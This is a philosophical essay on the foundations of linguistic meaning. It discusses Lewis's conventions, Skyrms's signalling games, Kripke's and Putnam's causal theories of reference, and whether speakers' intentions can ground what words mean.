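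Taking the strongest of the beliefs as the meaning repairs the account for the lanterns and for Lassie, but not for Speaks's counterexample, "I am actually a teacher". Whoever believes this also believes that she is a teacher. If the sentence is true, what it expresses is true in every possible situation, because "actually" refers to the real one. The belief that she is a teacher is stronger, since she might have been a plumber, so the repair wrongly makes that belief the sentence's meaning.

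Sentences with "actually" are special, and Lewis could try to explain them through the meanings of their parts. Speaks considers a strategy of this sort, which applies the theory only to simple sentences and uses them to build up the meanings of the rest. He doubts that anyone can define "simple" in a way that excludes all the counterexamples and still leaves enough sentences to build on. For example, "The ball is scarlet" seems simple, but anyone who believes that the ball is scarlet presumably also believes that it is red, so the sentence is correlated with both beliefs. At the very least, something besides the correlation between sentences and beliefs has to help determine meaning.

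### Signals without beliefs

Lewis's custodian and patriots reason about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) and earlier work that a population can reach a signalling system without any reasoning.

A hypothetical species of bird has two equally common predators, hawks and snakes. A bird that spots a predator can chirp or whistle. A bird that hears the call can hide in a bush, which works against hawks, or fly up, which works against snakes. Both birds get a payoff of 1 if the hearer escapes and 0 otherwise. The birds inherit their strategies, and successful ones spread. In the standard model of this process, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its present share and to the difference between its payoff and the average.

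Let *x* be the share of callers that chirp at hawks and whistle at snakes, and let the other callers do the reverse. Let *y* be the share of hearers that hide at a chirp and fly up at a whistle, and again let the others do the reverse. The first kind of caller has an expected payoff of *y* and the second kind 1 − *y*. The average is *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), so the shares change as follows:

- d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1)
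- d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(2*x* − 1)

Callers that chirp at hawks spread whenever more than half of the hearers hide when they hear a chirp, and those hearers spread whenever more than half of the callers chirp at hawks. If both kinds of caller and both kinds of hearer are present at the start, the whole population ends up chirping at hawks when *x* + *y* is greater than 1 and whistling at them when it is less than 1. A population that starts exactly on the line *x* + *y* = 1 moves towards an even mixture, where half of the calls fail, but any small disturbance off the line sends it to one of the two systems. Simon Huttegger showed in 2007 that nearly every starting point still leads to a signalling system when the population also includes birds that ignore the calls or always make the same one.

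Learning can produce the same result within a lifetime. Suppose the caller has an urn for each predator, containing one ball marked "chirp" and one marked "whistle". The hearer has an urn for each call, containing one ball marked "hide" and one marked "fly". Each bird draws a ball from the relevant urn, follows its label and puts it back. If the hearer escapes, each bird adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If their first success comes when the caller chirps at a hawk and the hearer hides, the chance of a chirp at the next hawk rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the chance that the hearer hides at the next chirp. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. The urns represent habits, and neither bird needs to know that the other exists.

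Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. Before any call, the probability of a hawk is 0.5. Once the population chirps only at hawks, the probability of a hawk given a chirp is 1. The chirp therefore carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information. If the birds chirp equally often at both predators, the probability stays at 0.5 and the chirp carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits.

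These processes don't always succeed. Suppose that nine predators in ten are hawks and the rest are snakes. A bird that hides at every call escapes 90% of the time. Flying up at a whistle beats hiding only if most whistles are for snakes. Since hawks are nine times as common, callers must be more than nine times as likely to whistle at a snake as at a hawk. Until they are, selection favours hearers that always hide. Callers gain nothing from a consistent code while hearers ignore it, so some populations never develop one. When the predators are equally common, any correlation between calls and predators makes listening worthwhile.

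With three or more states, a population can also settle on a code that is only partly reliable. Suppose there are three equally likely predators, three calls and three ways to escape. Callers make the same call for the first two predators and use the other two calls interchangeably for the third. Hearers always escape the third predator, but guess between the first two and are right half the time. The average payoff is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and no single bird can improve on it by changing its behaviour, even though a perfect code would give 1. In these models, callers and hearers benefit from the same outcomes. If callers gained from hearers' mistakes, a reliable code would be much harder to sustain.

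### Is the birds' code a convention?

The birds' code resembles a convention in that almost all the birds conform to it, an alternative would have worked as well, and a bird that deviates alone does worse. But the birds in the model have no beliefs about one another, so the code doesn't satisfy Lewis's second, third or sixth conditions. It satisfies the fourth only if a higher chance of survival counts as a preference. The code therefore isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. It would be one under a weaker definition, but conventions would then no longer have to be even partly grounded in intentional states.

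It is still unclear whether a chirp has the kind of content that a sentence has. It could mean "There is a hawk" or "Hide!", and in this game the two always go together. Lewis noticed the same ambiguity in human signals, and suggested that the answer depends on whether the sender or the receiver decides what to do. If the patriots have to think about how to respond to the lanterns, the signal is more like a report than a command. The birds in the model don't deliberate at all, so this distinction doesn't settle what a chirp means.

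Probabilities alone also don't determine whether a signal is false. Suppose callers mistake one predator for the other a tenth of the time, so that a chirp carries on average 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. When a bird chirps at a snake, Skyrms can call the chirp misleading, because it raises the probability of a hawk when there isn't one. But the chirp could mean "There is a hawk" and be false, or "There is probably a hawk" and be true, a difference that matters a great deal for English sentences.

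The code also has no structure. Being able to chirp at hawks doesn't enable a bird to say that there was a hawk yesterday or that there are no hawks in Turin. "Peano was Italian" calls for no particular response from the hearer, and the state of affairs it reports is long past. The models can be made more complex, and Skyrms and others have studied games with combinations of signals and longer chains of inference. The two-signal game shows that an arbitrary signal can come to carry information, and keep carrying it, without any intentional states, but showing the same for sentences would take a good deal more.

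### Sentences that nobody could utter

Many English sentences are too long for anyone to say. A sentence that repeats "Peano was Italian" ten billion times, joined by "and", would take more than three hundred years to say at one clause per second, but it still has a meaning and is true.

A language could match English on every sentence short enough to use, but have every longer sentence mean that snow is green. English speakers have never uttered one of the longer sentences, so they have never uttered one without believing what it means in this language. They are therefore truthful in this language as well as in English.

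Trust doesn't separate the two languages, because people have no practice of trusting the longer sentences in either one. John Hawthorne argued in a 1990 note on *Languages and Language* that if someone did produce one of these sentences, hearers wouldn't believe what it means in English. Lewis agreed in his reply, *Meaning Without Use* (1992). A hearer would suspect that the speaker was trying to win a bet or delay a vote, or had gone mad.

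Lewis's solution was to let the convention cover only the sentences that people can use, and to let grammar determine the meanings of the rest. A grammar that assigns the right meanings to short sentences also assigns meanings to long ones. But infinitely many grammars fit the short sentences, including one with a special clause about snow for the long ones. Lewis called grammars of that sort "bent" and held that only "straight" ones count. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to count in twos from examples and goes on "1000, 1004, 1008" is consistent with those examples but continues them in a bent way.

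Lewis had doubted in 1975 that anyone could make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. His reply to Hawthorne is compatible with that doubt, because it requires only that the straight grammars agree about the long sentences. But the reply makes convention at most a partial ground of meaning for the longest sentences, since nothing that English speakers believe or prefer about one another makes one grammar straight and another bent. Someone who denies that straight and bent grammars differ objectively will have to say that those sentences have no definite meaning.

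The convention leaves a similar gap for words. Because it concerns the truth of whole sentences, it can't by itself rule out the grammar that swaps Peano and Gödel. Lewis can exclude that grammar if it is also bent, and in the 1980s he had already defended a related idea about reference, called reference magnetism.

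## Reference from causal history

According to reference magnetism, words tend to refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit their use. Lewis could use this idea to reject the swap of Peano and Gödel, because the swap requires "was Italian" to stand for a contrived property that treats those two men differently from everyone else. A more obvious reason why "Peano" refers to Peano is that his family and colleagues called him by that name, and other people picked it up from them and passed it on to today's students.

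In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, Kripke explained reference by causal history. He also argued against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it.

### Gödel, Schmidt and Peano

Kripke rejected the view that a name refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions a speaker associates with it, with the important ones counting for more. Many people have heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to imagine that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description, so a descriptivist has to say that these people are talking about Schmidt when they use the name "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him.

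This example is fictional, but Peano provides a real one. Many people think he discovered the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited Dedekind in a footnote. If descriptions determined reference, a student whose only belief about Peano was that he discovered the axioms would refer to Dedekind by "Peano". Her sentence "Peano was Italian" would then be false, since Dedekind was German, and "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true instead of a common mistake.

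A descriptivist might try a more cautious description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". Kripke objected that everyone else may have found out about Schmidt. Most people would then attribute the proof to Schmidt, yet the speaker, who hasn't heard, would still have a false belief about Gödel. The description is also circular if the whole community relies on it, because each person would mean by "Gödel" the man whom the others credit, and the others would be crediting whoever they mean by "Gödel".

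Descriptivists can also accept Kripke's judgements about all these cases. They can reply that some facts determine what a name refers to, so a correct theory of reference will state those facts and so supply a description that fits the right man. Soames, in *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), identifies this as the idea behind later defences of descriptivism, on which speakers follow the theory implicitly without being able to state it. Causal descriptivists, who build a name's history into its meaning, can argue this way. Kripke answered that such a description would occur only to people who had mastered a complicated theory of reference, and that the theory, rather than the speaker's knowledge of the description, would then explain how the name refers. He seems right, because if a history connects the student's word with Peano, it does so whether or not she can describe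 it.

### From the naming to the present use

On Kripke's picture, a name's history begins with what he calls a baptism, when someone gives a thing its name. Parents choose a name for their baby, or an astronomer points at a star and names it Alpha Centauri. People can also name something by describing it. Kripke suggests that Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. The description fixed which planet the name refers to, but it didn't become the name's meaning. Le Verrier could consistently think that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, Neptune would not have caused those irregularities.

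The parents then use the name with their friends, who use it with other people, and each person learns it from someone who already uses it. A man at the end of such a chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if all he knows is that Feynman is "a physicist or something". He doesn't have to be able to tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, or remember who first mentioned Feynman to him.

The actual chain matters here, not the speaker's opinion about it. Suppose a man learns "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but later believes he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy and has never heard of the orator. On Kripke's view, the man still refers to the orator. If he had fixed the reference by telling himself that Cicero is whoever Jones calls by that name, he would be referring to the spy.

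Intentional states enter this history at the naming, because whoever names a thing must have it in mind, by perceiving it or by thinking of a description. Kripke thought that they enter again whenever the name passes to a new speaker, who must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from. In his example, he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his aardvark. His use of the name is causally connected to the French emperor, as are the uses of everyone who learns the aardvark's name from him, but none of them is referring to the emperor. A causal chain therefore does not fully ground reference, and Kripke took the intention to keep the same reference to be part of what is missing.

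Kripke did not claim to explain reference in other terms, since a deferential intention is itself about reference. The account isn't circular, because each speaker's intention concerns what an earlier speaker referred to, and the series begins with the naming. But he assumed here that people can have intentions with this content. He later asked, in his work on rule-following, what makes anyone mean one thing rather than another.

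Kripke called his causal account a better picture of reference, not a theory with necessary and sufficient conditions. He said he was "sort of too lazy at the moment" to supply the conditions, and he doubted that anyone would ever find a complete set. Two of his examples show how hard that would be. In the first, a teacher tells his class that Newton was the first person to think that a force pulls things to the earth, and the children acquire a false belief about Newton. In the second, the teacher says that George Smith was the first to square the circle. He has made this up, using his next-door neighbour's name because it was the first he thought of. A causal chain leads from the children to the neighbour, but Kripke was not sure that they now believe anything about him.

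### Water and XYZ

Hilary Putnam came to a similar conclusion about words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold". In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth might have had a double on Twin Earth with the same sensations and the same opinions about the liquid he called "water". (Their bodies would differ, since ours contain water, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

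Putnam judged that "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If so, what goes on in a speaker's head doesn't by itself determine what his words refer to. The reference differs because people on Earth applied "water" to samples of H₂O and meant it to cover whatever was the same liquid. Kripke made a similar point about a story describing a substance that looks like gold. The description doesn't settle whether the story is about gold or iron pyrites (fool's gold). To find out, one has to trace the story back to the substance that gave rise to it.

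Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of thoughts can vary in the same way. In his example, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagines the patient with the same physical history in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for other ailments too, including the one in his thigh. In that community, according to Burge, the patient would not have a belief about arthritis. Jackman argues that Lewis's account of convention can't allow the content of thoughts to depend on community usage in this way.

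### What exactly did they name?

Parents who look at their baby and name her Alpha are causally connected to her, but also to her face and the surface of her skin. Henry Jackman points out in *Causal theories of reference* that someone who introduces a person's name isn't naming that person's jaw or family. Causal connection alone therefore doesn't determine what "Alpha" refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because the parents name what is in front of them as a person.

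A longer causal story wouldn't help either. In *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination*, Pepp adapts an example from Quine, who noticed that rabbits and undetached rabbit parts have the same effects. Someone who knew every cause of our use of "rabbit" still couldn't tell from those causes which of the two the word refers to. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter.

Words for kinds raise the same problem, since an explorer who points at a platypus is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. The usual remedy is to add a general idea to the naming, so that the explorer intends to name this species, or this kind of animal. That brings back a little of the descriptivism that Kripke rejected, so the idea should not be too specific. *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, a reply to Max Deutsch, describes a person who introduces the word "platypus" without knowing any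 of the animal's distinguishing properties, and who may even believe that it isn't a mammal. The naming still seems to succeed. Even "animal" may be too specific, because Putnam thought we could discover that all cats are robots, and presumably we would still call them cats.

A different remedy is reference magnetism, the view that the word refers to the most natural candidate whatever the explorer has in mind. Jackman's reading of Putnam counts against this. Putnam held that a liquid's hidden structure determines what its name covers because structure is normally what is important about a liquid, and that importance depends on people's interests. He also considered an animal that matched dogs in its molecules and genes but had a completely separate evolutionary history. A molecular biologist would count it as a dog and an evolutionary biologist would not, and neither classification is obviously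 more natural.

The same is true of Twin Earth. If the people who introduced "water" had cared only about whether a liquid was good to drink, the word might have referred to both H₂O and XYZ. So the namer's intentional states affect which kind or object a name refers to, even when a sample is in plain view.

### Smith, Jones and the leaves

Two people see Jones raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Smith. One of them says, "Smith is raking the leaves." In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Kripke applied the distinction between speaker meaning and expression meaning to cases like this. The semantic referent of a name is what it stands for in the speaker's language, here Smith. The speaker's referent is the thing she wants to talk about on this occasion and believes to be the semantic referent, here Jones. The name isn't ambiguous, and she will withdraw her statement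 when she finds out who the man is.

Pepp gives two possible explanations of why Jones is the speaker's referent: the sight of Jones led to the remark, or Jones fits a description in the speaker's intention, such as "the man I am looking at". The explanations differ when a speaker mistakes a rock for a man and remarks on it. No man fits the description, but on the causal explanation the speaker is referring to the rock. If the causal explanation is correct, causal history helps determine what intentions are about as well as what names refer to.

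Followers of Grice want to derive semantic reference from speaker's reference. J. P. Smit argues that if semantic reference is speaker's reference that has become conventional, then both the causal theory and descriptivism are false. Bianchi (2019) objects that Kripke's definition of speaker's reference is unsuitable for Grice's project. The definition mentions the semantic referent, so using it to explain semantic reference would be circular.

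### How Madagascar got its name

"Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. According to Gareth Evans, Marco Polo misunderstood local usage and applied the name to the island off the coast. Sattig's *Proper name change* (1998) explains why this is a problem for Kripke. A chain of communication runs from the mainland through Polo to us, and Polo intended to use the name for the same place as earlier speakers did. Kripke's account therefore seems to imply that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island.

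Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two babies after their mothers have named them, and nobody ever finds out. The man everyone calls "Jack" for the rest of his life is surely Jack, even though his mother gave that name to the other baby.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the bearer and can recognise it, so they can add new information to what people say under that name. Consumers have only heard of the bearer and rely on what producers have passed on. Almost everyone who uses the name "Peano" today is a consumer, since Peano died in 1932. On this account, consumers refer to whatever the producers were dealing with. Reference still depends on the name's history, but the original naming doesn't settle it, because a name can change its bearer if producers consistently apply it to something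 new. Sailors who landed on the island and mapped it under the name "Madagascar" became producers, and the stories that reached Europe under that name were then about the island.

Kripke replied in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity* that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the old link to the mainland. He explained this by the social character of names, which people use to communicate with other speakers of their language. He admitted that the reply needed more work, including a way to separate an intention to use a name for a certain object from a mere belief that the object is the only one with some property. Without that separation, Schmidt would take over Gödel's name. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) explains the difference by distinguishing de re attitudes, which concern a particular thing, from de dicto attitudes, which concern whatever fits a description. A sailor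 who looks at the island and calls it "Madagascar" has a de re intention about it. Someone who believes that whoever proved incompleteness was Gödel has no such intention about Schmidt.

But a de re intention can't change what a name refers to by itself. Cappelen and Deutsch point out in *Reference Without Deference* that a speaker who mistakes Jones for Smith also wants to talk about the man she sees, and "Smith" doesn't become a name for Jones. Changing the reference presumably takes many such uses, and nobody has said how many. *Madagascar revisited* dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death, which fits the idea that his mistake alone didn't change the reference.

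Michaelson, in *The Vagaries of Reference*, answers Evans by treating the utterance of a name as an event with some features that become clear only in retrospect. The assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914 began a world war, though nobody could have known this that day. Similarly, an early use of "Madagascar" for the island might count as the start of a new practice only because of what later speakers did.

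### Alfred the anarchist

If the reference of "Madagascar" changed even though everyone intended to preserve it, a chain of speakers with deferential intentions is not enough to preserve a name's reference. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that these intentions are not necessary either. Their example is Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and refuses to defer to anyone. He asks his neighbour about the noise at night and hears that it comes from a newborn baby, Alpha. Alfred has trained himself not to form the intention Kripke requires, but when he later complains that "this kid, Alpha, makes a ruckus at night", he seems to be talking about Alpha.

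Cappelen and Deutsch also reject the common view that laypeople share the meaning of a word like "arthritis" by deferring to experts. Putnam wrote that people who can't recognise gold can rely on others who can, but they read him as describing only how people find out whether something is gold. People who trust gurus and not doctors still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. If all the world's experts on quotation died in a plane crash, the rest of us could still use the word "quotation".

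The argument against experts is more convincing than the example of Alfred. Alfred evidently wants to complain about the baby his neighbour mentioned, and he can intend to do that without any intention about reference and without thinking of himself as deferring to anyone. Another character, loosely modelled on Noam Chomsky, considers the whole idea of reference incoherent, but he too could intend to ask about his neighbour's baby. These examples show that a speaker doesn't need an intention explicitly about reference, but they don't show that he can do without any intention to talk about what other people were talking about.

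Even if Cappelen and Deutsch are right that names can pass from speaker to speaker without an intention to preserve reference, Kripke could still explain the aardvark case. They suggest, without committing themselves to it, that an intention to rename something may interrupt a chain even if no intention is needed to continue it. A name would then keep its reference by default, and Kripke's pet would be called "Napoleon" because he had intentionally given the name a new bearer. The aardvark case is therefore evidence that intentions can break a chain, but it does not show that they are needed to continue one, which is what Kripke wanted it to prove.

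Intending to rename something isn't always enough. Cappelen and Deutsch note that a speaker can't make "dog" mean cat just by wanting it to. But people have the authority to name their pets, as parents do to name their children, so the aardvark's owner can make "Napoleon" refer to his pet just by intending it to.

After that, he has two names that sound the same. He might tell a guest that Napoleon died on Saint Helena and, a minute later, that Napoleon needs feeding. His intentions are the obvious candidate for what makes the first remark about the emperor and the second about the aardvark. A causal theorist could answer instead that each utterance continues whichever series of earlier uses produced it. Bianchi has tried to develop Kripke's picture in this direction, using David Kaplan's notion of repeating a word. If a speaker can repeat a word only by intending to, every link in the chain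 still involves an intention about the word, though not about its reference. If mere copying counts as repetition, a name could keep its reference even when it passes through a link with no intentional states, such as a machine.

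## Whether intentional states can count as metasemantic grounds

Grice, Lewis and Kripke all explain linguistic meaning at least partly by states of mind. Grice appeals to speakers' intentions to produce responses, Lewis to their beliefs that other people are truthful, and Kripke to their intentions to use a name as they heard others use it. Each of these states is about something, so it has content of its own. One might object that these philosophers explain the content of words only by assuming that thoughts already have content.

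A more ambitious objection is that facts about intentional states can't be metasemantic facts at all. No philosopher seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. A metasemantic fact grounds a semantic fact without being a semantic fact itself.
2. A fact about an intentional state is a fact about content, because it includes what the state represents.
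3. Facts about content are semantic facts.
4. Therefore, facts about intentional states are not metasemantic facts.

Grindrod (2024) raises a closely related worry in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. If using a name requires Kripke's intention, and using an ambiguous word like "bank" requires an intention that selects one of its meanings, then a theory of linguistic meaning may lead back to a theory of mental content. But Grindrod doesn't conclude that intentions can't be metasemantic grounds, and also calls theories of mental content "metasemantic".

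Premise 1 requires metasemantic facts to be non-semantic, a condition missing from the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows. But the condition excludes facts that help explain meaning and still belong to semantics. For example, "Peano was Italian" means what it does partly because "Peano" refers to Peano, and a theory that stopped there would still be semantics.

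Suppose a student learns the name "Peano" from a lecturer and intends to refer to whoever the lecturer was referring to. The content of her intention is about reference. If the argument is sound, this intention is not part of the metasemantics of her word, which leaves only the causal link between her use and the lecturer's. Kripke added the intention because causal links alone can't distinguish Napoleon the French emperor from an aardvark with the same name.

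Lewis's account would lose even more. Without the beliefs and expectations behind his convention of truthfulness and trust, it would be left with only a pattern in the noises people make and how they react to them, much like the alarm calls of Skyrms's birds.

Some philosophers would welcome excluding intentions from the metasemantic grounds. Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, rejects the idea that intentions to refer determine reference, as well as Grice's idea that communicative intentions constitute speaker meaning. By contrast, *Demonstrative Reference* (2005) assigns the intentions behind words like "that" to metasemantics, which the argument rules out.

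### Intentions that select a word

Another reason to keep intentions out of metasemantics, which doesn't depend on their having content, is that they may only settle which word or language a speaker is using. Kaplan and the philosopher John Perry call facts that settle this "presemantic", because they do so before any question about reference arises.

Perry (1994) contrasts homonyms with words like "I". A hearer uses context to work out which of two homonyms a speaker is using. With "I", the hearer still needs context after identifying the word and its meaning, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

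Names that sound alike can be treated as homonyms. Kaplan (1990) holds that the content of a proper name is just its referent, and that the name is only the medium. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two words for one planet, and the emperor Napoleon and a pet aardvark called Napoleon have different names that sound alike. When the aardvark's owner says that Napoleon needs feeding, his intention makes this a use of the pet's name. That name already referred to the aardvark, so his intention doesn't give it its reference.

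This works well once both names exist, but not for the day the owner named his pet. His intention then helped to create a word that refers to an aardvark, rather than to choose between two existing words. Even in his later remarks, his intention does more than the label "presemantic" suggests. A later remark is about the aardvark because he is using the pet's name and that name refers to the aardvark. If his intention helps to ground the fact that he is using that name, by transitivity it helps to ground what his remark is about. This later intention is therefore a metasemantic ground for the token, though not for the type.

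The intention behind "that" isn't presemantic. In the shell game, everyone knows which word the player has used and what it means in English, but her intention may still determine which shell she picked.

The distinction between presemantic and metasemantic facts disappears for whole languages. Lewis's languages exist whether or not anyone speaks them, so metasemantics only has to explain why a population uses one language and not another. If that explanation were presemantic, all of metasemantics would be too, and intentions would be no less metasemantic than any other proposed ground.

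### Two senses of "semantic"

The four-step argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "semantic", which in a narrow sense applies only to facts about expressions and in a wide sense also applies to facts about what thoughts represent. Grindrod follows the wide usage and treats "meaningful", "intentional" and "representational" as synonyms.

If "semantic" has its narrow sense, premise 3 is false. A student's belief that Peano was Italian is a fact about her, not about an expression, and she could have it without knowing any English. Even if beliefs are sentences in an inner language, as some philosophers think, her belief would be a sentence of that language, not of English. If "semantic" has its wide sense, premise 3 is true by definition. But premise 1 then means that nothing with content can be a metasemantic ground, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

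In *Private Investigators and Public Speakers*, Sandgren defends Lewis's 1997 claim that we usually can't read the content of a belief off the sentence that expresses it, or the reverse. He calls this autonomism and bases it on what each kind of content is for. Language lets people communicate and coordinate, so what a sentence means shouldn't change whenever one speaker is confused. Beliefs guide what a person does, so their content should reflect that person's confusions.

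One of his examples adapts Burge's case about arthritis. Freda, a basketball player, tells her doctor that she thinks she has arthritis in her thigh. The doctor can understand and correct her because "arthritis" means the same thing when she says it as when anyone else does. But to explain how Freda reasons and behaves before anyone corrects her, we need her own mistaken idea of the disease. Similarly, a detective who thinks that Bronwyn is a masked vigilante will rush to arrest her if he learns that she is in her office. Bronwyn's colleagues could express the same news in the same words without wanting to go there.

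Lewis went further and held that people could communicate even if their thoughts had nothing in common. Two people might each own many boxes of beetles. Each could look only into their own boxes, and no beetle in one collection would resemble any in the other. They could still develop signals for the boxes and coordinate what they do with them.

Stalnaker disagrees with Sandgren and thinks that a sentence typically has the same content as the belief it expresses. Even if he is right, premise 3 would still fail in the narrow sense. The fact that a student has the belief is different from the fact that the sentence has that meaning, since either could hold without the other.

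Autonomism makes it harder to say how beliefs give sentences their meanings. On the simplest theory, a sentence means whatever its speakers believe when they sincerely utter it. If every speaker's belief is slightly different, there may be no single belief that gives the sentence its meaning. Lewis's theory can accommodate these differences more easily, because truthfulness requires only that speakers believe their sentences to be true in the language they share. Freda meets this condition because she believes her sentence is true in that language, even though she is mistaken.

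### Grounds with grounds of their own

Someone could still defend the wide reading of premise 1 by saying that metasemantics ought to explain how there is any content at all. Explaining words by intentions would then be unfinished, but an unfinished explanation can state real grounds. The drivers' picketing helps to ground their strike, even though picketing is itself a form of industrial action and holds in virtue of people walking about with signs. By transitivity, the walking also helps to ground the strike, but the picketing is still a ground.

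Intentions could likewise be grounded in facts about brains and their surroundings, and in turn ground facts about meaning. The argument would then support only the weaker conclusion that contentful facts can't be the ultimate grounds of all content. Most of the philosophers it targets could accept that, since they never claimed otherwise.

Kripke's chain also shows that premise 1 is too strict for individual links. The student refers to Peano because she intends to preserve her lecturer's reference and because her lecturer was referring to Peano. The fact about the lecturer is semantic even in the narrow sense, yet it helps ground what the student's word refers to. Only the start of the chain has to be something other than a use of the name.

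Christopher Gauker has argued that it is circular to explain what "that" refers to by what the speaker intends it to refer to. Lewerentz and Marschall, in *Metasemantics, intentions and circularity*, reply that he misconstrues the aim of metasemantics, which is to find the grounds of semantic facts. The explanation uses "refer" twice, but what the word refers to and what the speaker intends it to refer to are different facts. A chair can adjourn a meeting by declaring it adjourned, and this doesn't make the adjournment explain itself, because adjournment is only part of the declaration's content. Reference is likewise only part of the content of the speaker's intention.

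Lewerentz and Marschall separate this charge from two others. One is that the explanation is uninformative. That seems unfair, since on this explanation the reference in the shell game depends on what the player intends rather than where she points. The other, which they call intentional bootstrapping, is that nobody could have such an intention. To intend a word to refer to a shell, a speaker presumably has to think she can succeed, but it seems that only the intention itself would make her succeed. The chair doesn't have this problem, because the rules already give her the power to adjourn meetings. Speakers today don't have it either, because they have an established practice of using "that". The first speakers had no such practice, but they could still have intended to draw someone's attention to a thing, and that intention isn't about reference.

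### Minds first, or language first

Whether intentional states can ground linguistic meaning depends on whether they have their content independently of language. Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars argued about this in 1956, in letters that Speaks quotes. Chisholm thought that philosophers could explain the intentional features of language in terms of belief and other attitudes. Sellars replied that philosophers could analyse talk about speech without presupposing mental acts, and that the categories we apply to thoughts are the ones we use to talk about speech. According to Speaks, the vast majority of philosophers have sided with Chisholm, and Grice and Lewis belong to this tradition.

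If linguistic meaning grounds the content of thoughts, as Sellars's view suggests, then intentions can't ground linguistic meaning in the way Grice proposed, because grounding is asymmetric. This defence of the conclusion is better than the four-step argument because it doesn't depend on how we use the word "semantic". But Sellars's claim was about our concepts, and we can acquire the concept of a thing before the concept of its grounds, as people did with lightning and electricity.

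Donald Davidson denied that either mind or language is more basic than the other. If a visitor hears a stranger call out an unfamiliar sentence as a tram approaches, she can take it to mean that a tram is coming only if she assumes that he believes one is. But often the best way to find out what he believes is to understand what he says. Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, from evidence about which sentences people hold true and in what circumstances. This doesn't require belief and meaning to ground each other, which would violate the asymmetry of grounding, because both might be grounded in the facts the interpreter starts from. But those facts include mental states, since holding a sentence true is an attitude.

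Ruth Millikan also avoids choosing between mind and language. As Grindrod explains, she accounts for the content of both words and thoughts by their functions, rather than reducing the content of words to that of thoughts. The function of a kind of word or mental state is to do whatever led to its being reproduced.

### Speaks's case against putting minds first

Speaks argues that no small repair can fix Grice's analysis of speaker meaning. An unfaithful husband tells his wife, "I love you, though I know you won't believe that." He is serious, and both parts are true. Since anyone who means a conjunction means each part of it, he means that he loves her. But he knows that she won't believe it, and people can't intend to bring about what they know won't happen. So he means that he loves her without intending her to believe it.

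Speaks expects that if a follower of Grice replaces belief with some other response, another sentence of this kind will provide a counterexample. Against Keiser's version, on which speakers intend to direct attention, one might offer the example of a father who tells a teenager absorbed in her phone, "Dinner is at six, though I know you're not listening." This example is less convincing than the husband's remark, because the father probably hopes that some of what he says will get through. If he were certain that none of it would, he would have little reason to speak.

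Philosophers who put minds first might give up looking for an analysis and claim only that meanings supervene on attitudes, so that two possible worlds can't differ in what words mean unless they also differ in what people believe, want or intend. The reverse doesn't hold, because two worlds can differ in whether Bob has a passing desire for a cupcake without differing in what any word means. This asymmetry doesn't establish that attitudes are more basic than meanings, because, as Speaks points out, attitudes plausibly supervene in the same one-sided way on word meanings together with perceptions and dispositions to act. By the same reasoning, a group of facts that includes meanings would be more basic than attitudes.

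His most original example is set in 2695. A historian of American sport finds an old magazine story about Pete Rose, whom the baseball authorities banned for betting on games. Until then, nobody alive had heard of him. When the historian tells a colleague about "this guy, Pete Rose", the name refers to the same man as it does for us. The archive may contain no description that fits only him, so the historian could hardly have given the name its reference. The name must therefore have already referred to Rose in 2694, when no one had any thoughts about him.

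A word's meaning at a given time therefore doesn't depend only on people's attitudes at that time. Speaks compares this to a law, which stays in force without legislators having to keep passing it. He concludes that a theory of meaning needs one account of how people introduce a word and another of how its meaning persists. The example also reverses the usual order, in which thought comes before meaning, because the historian can think about Rose only through a name that already refers to him.

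Mind-first theories can accommodate the example if they count past attitudes among the grounds of meaning. Speaks himself accepts that meanings depend on the whole history of people's attitudes, and he thinks that perception may explain how people introduce many words. The example is also consistent with asymmetry, because the name's reference in 2694 helps ground the historian's belief in 2695, but the belief doesn't help ground what the name referred to a year earlier. The example does refute the claim that public language always gets its content from people's current thoughts.

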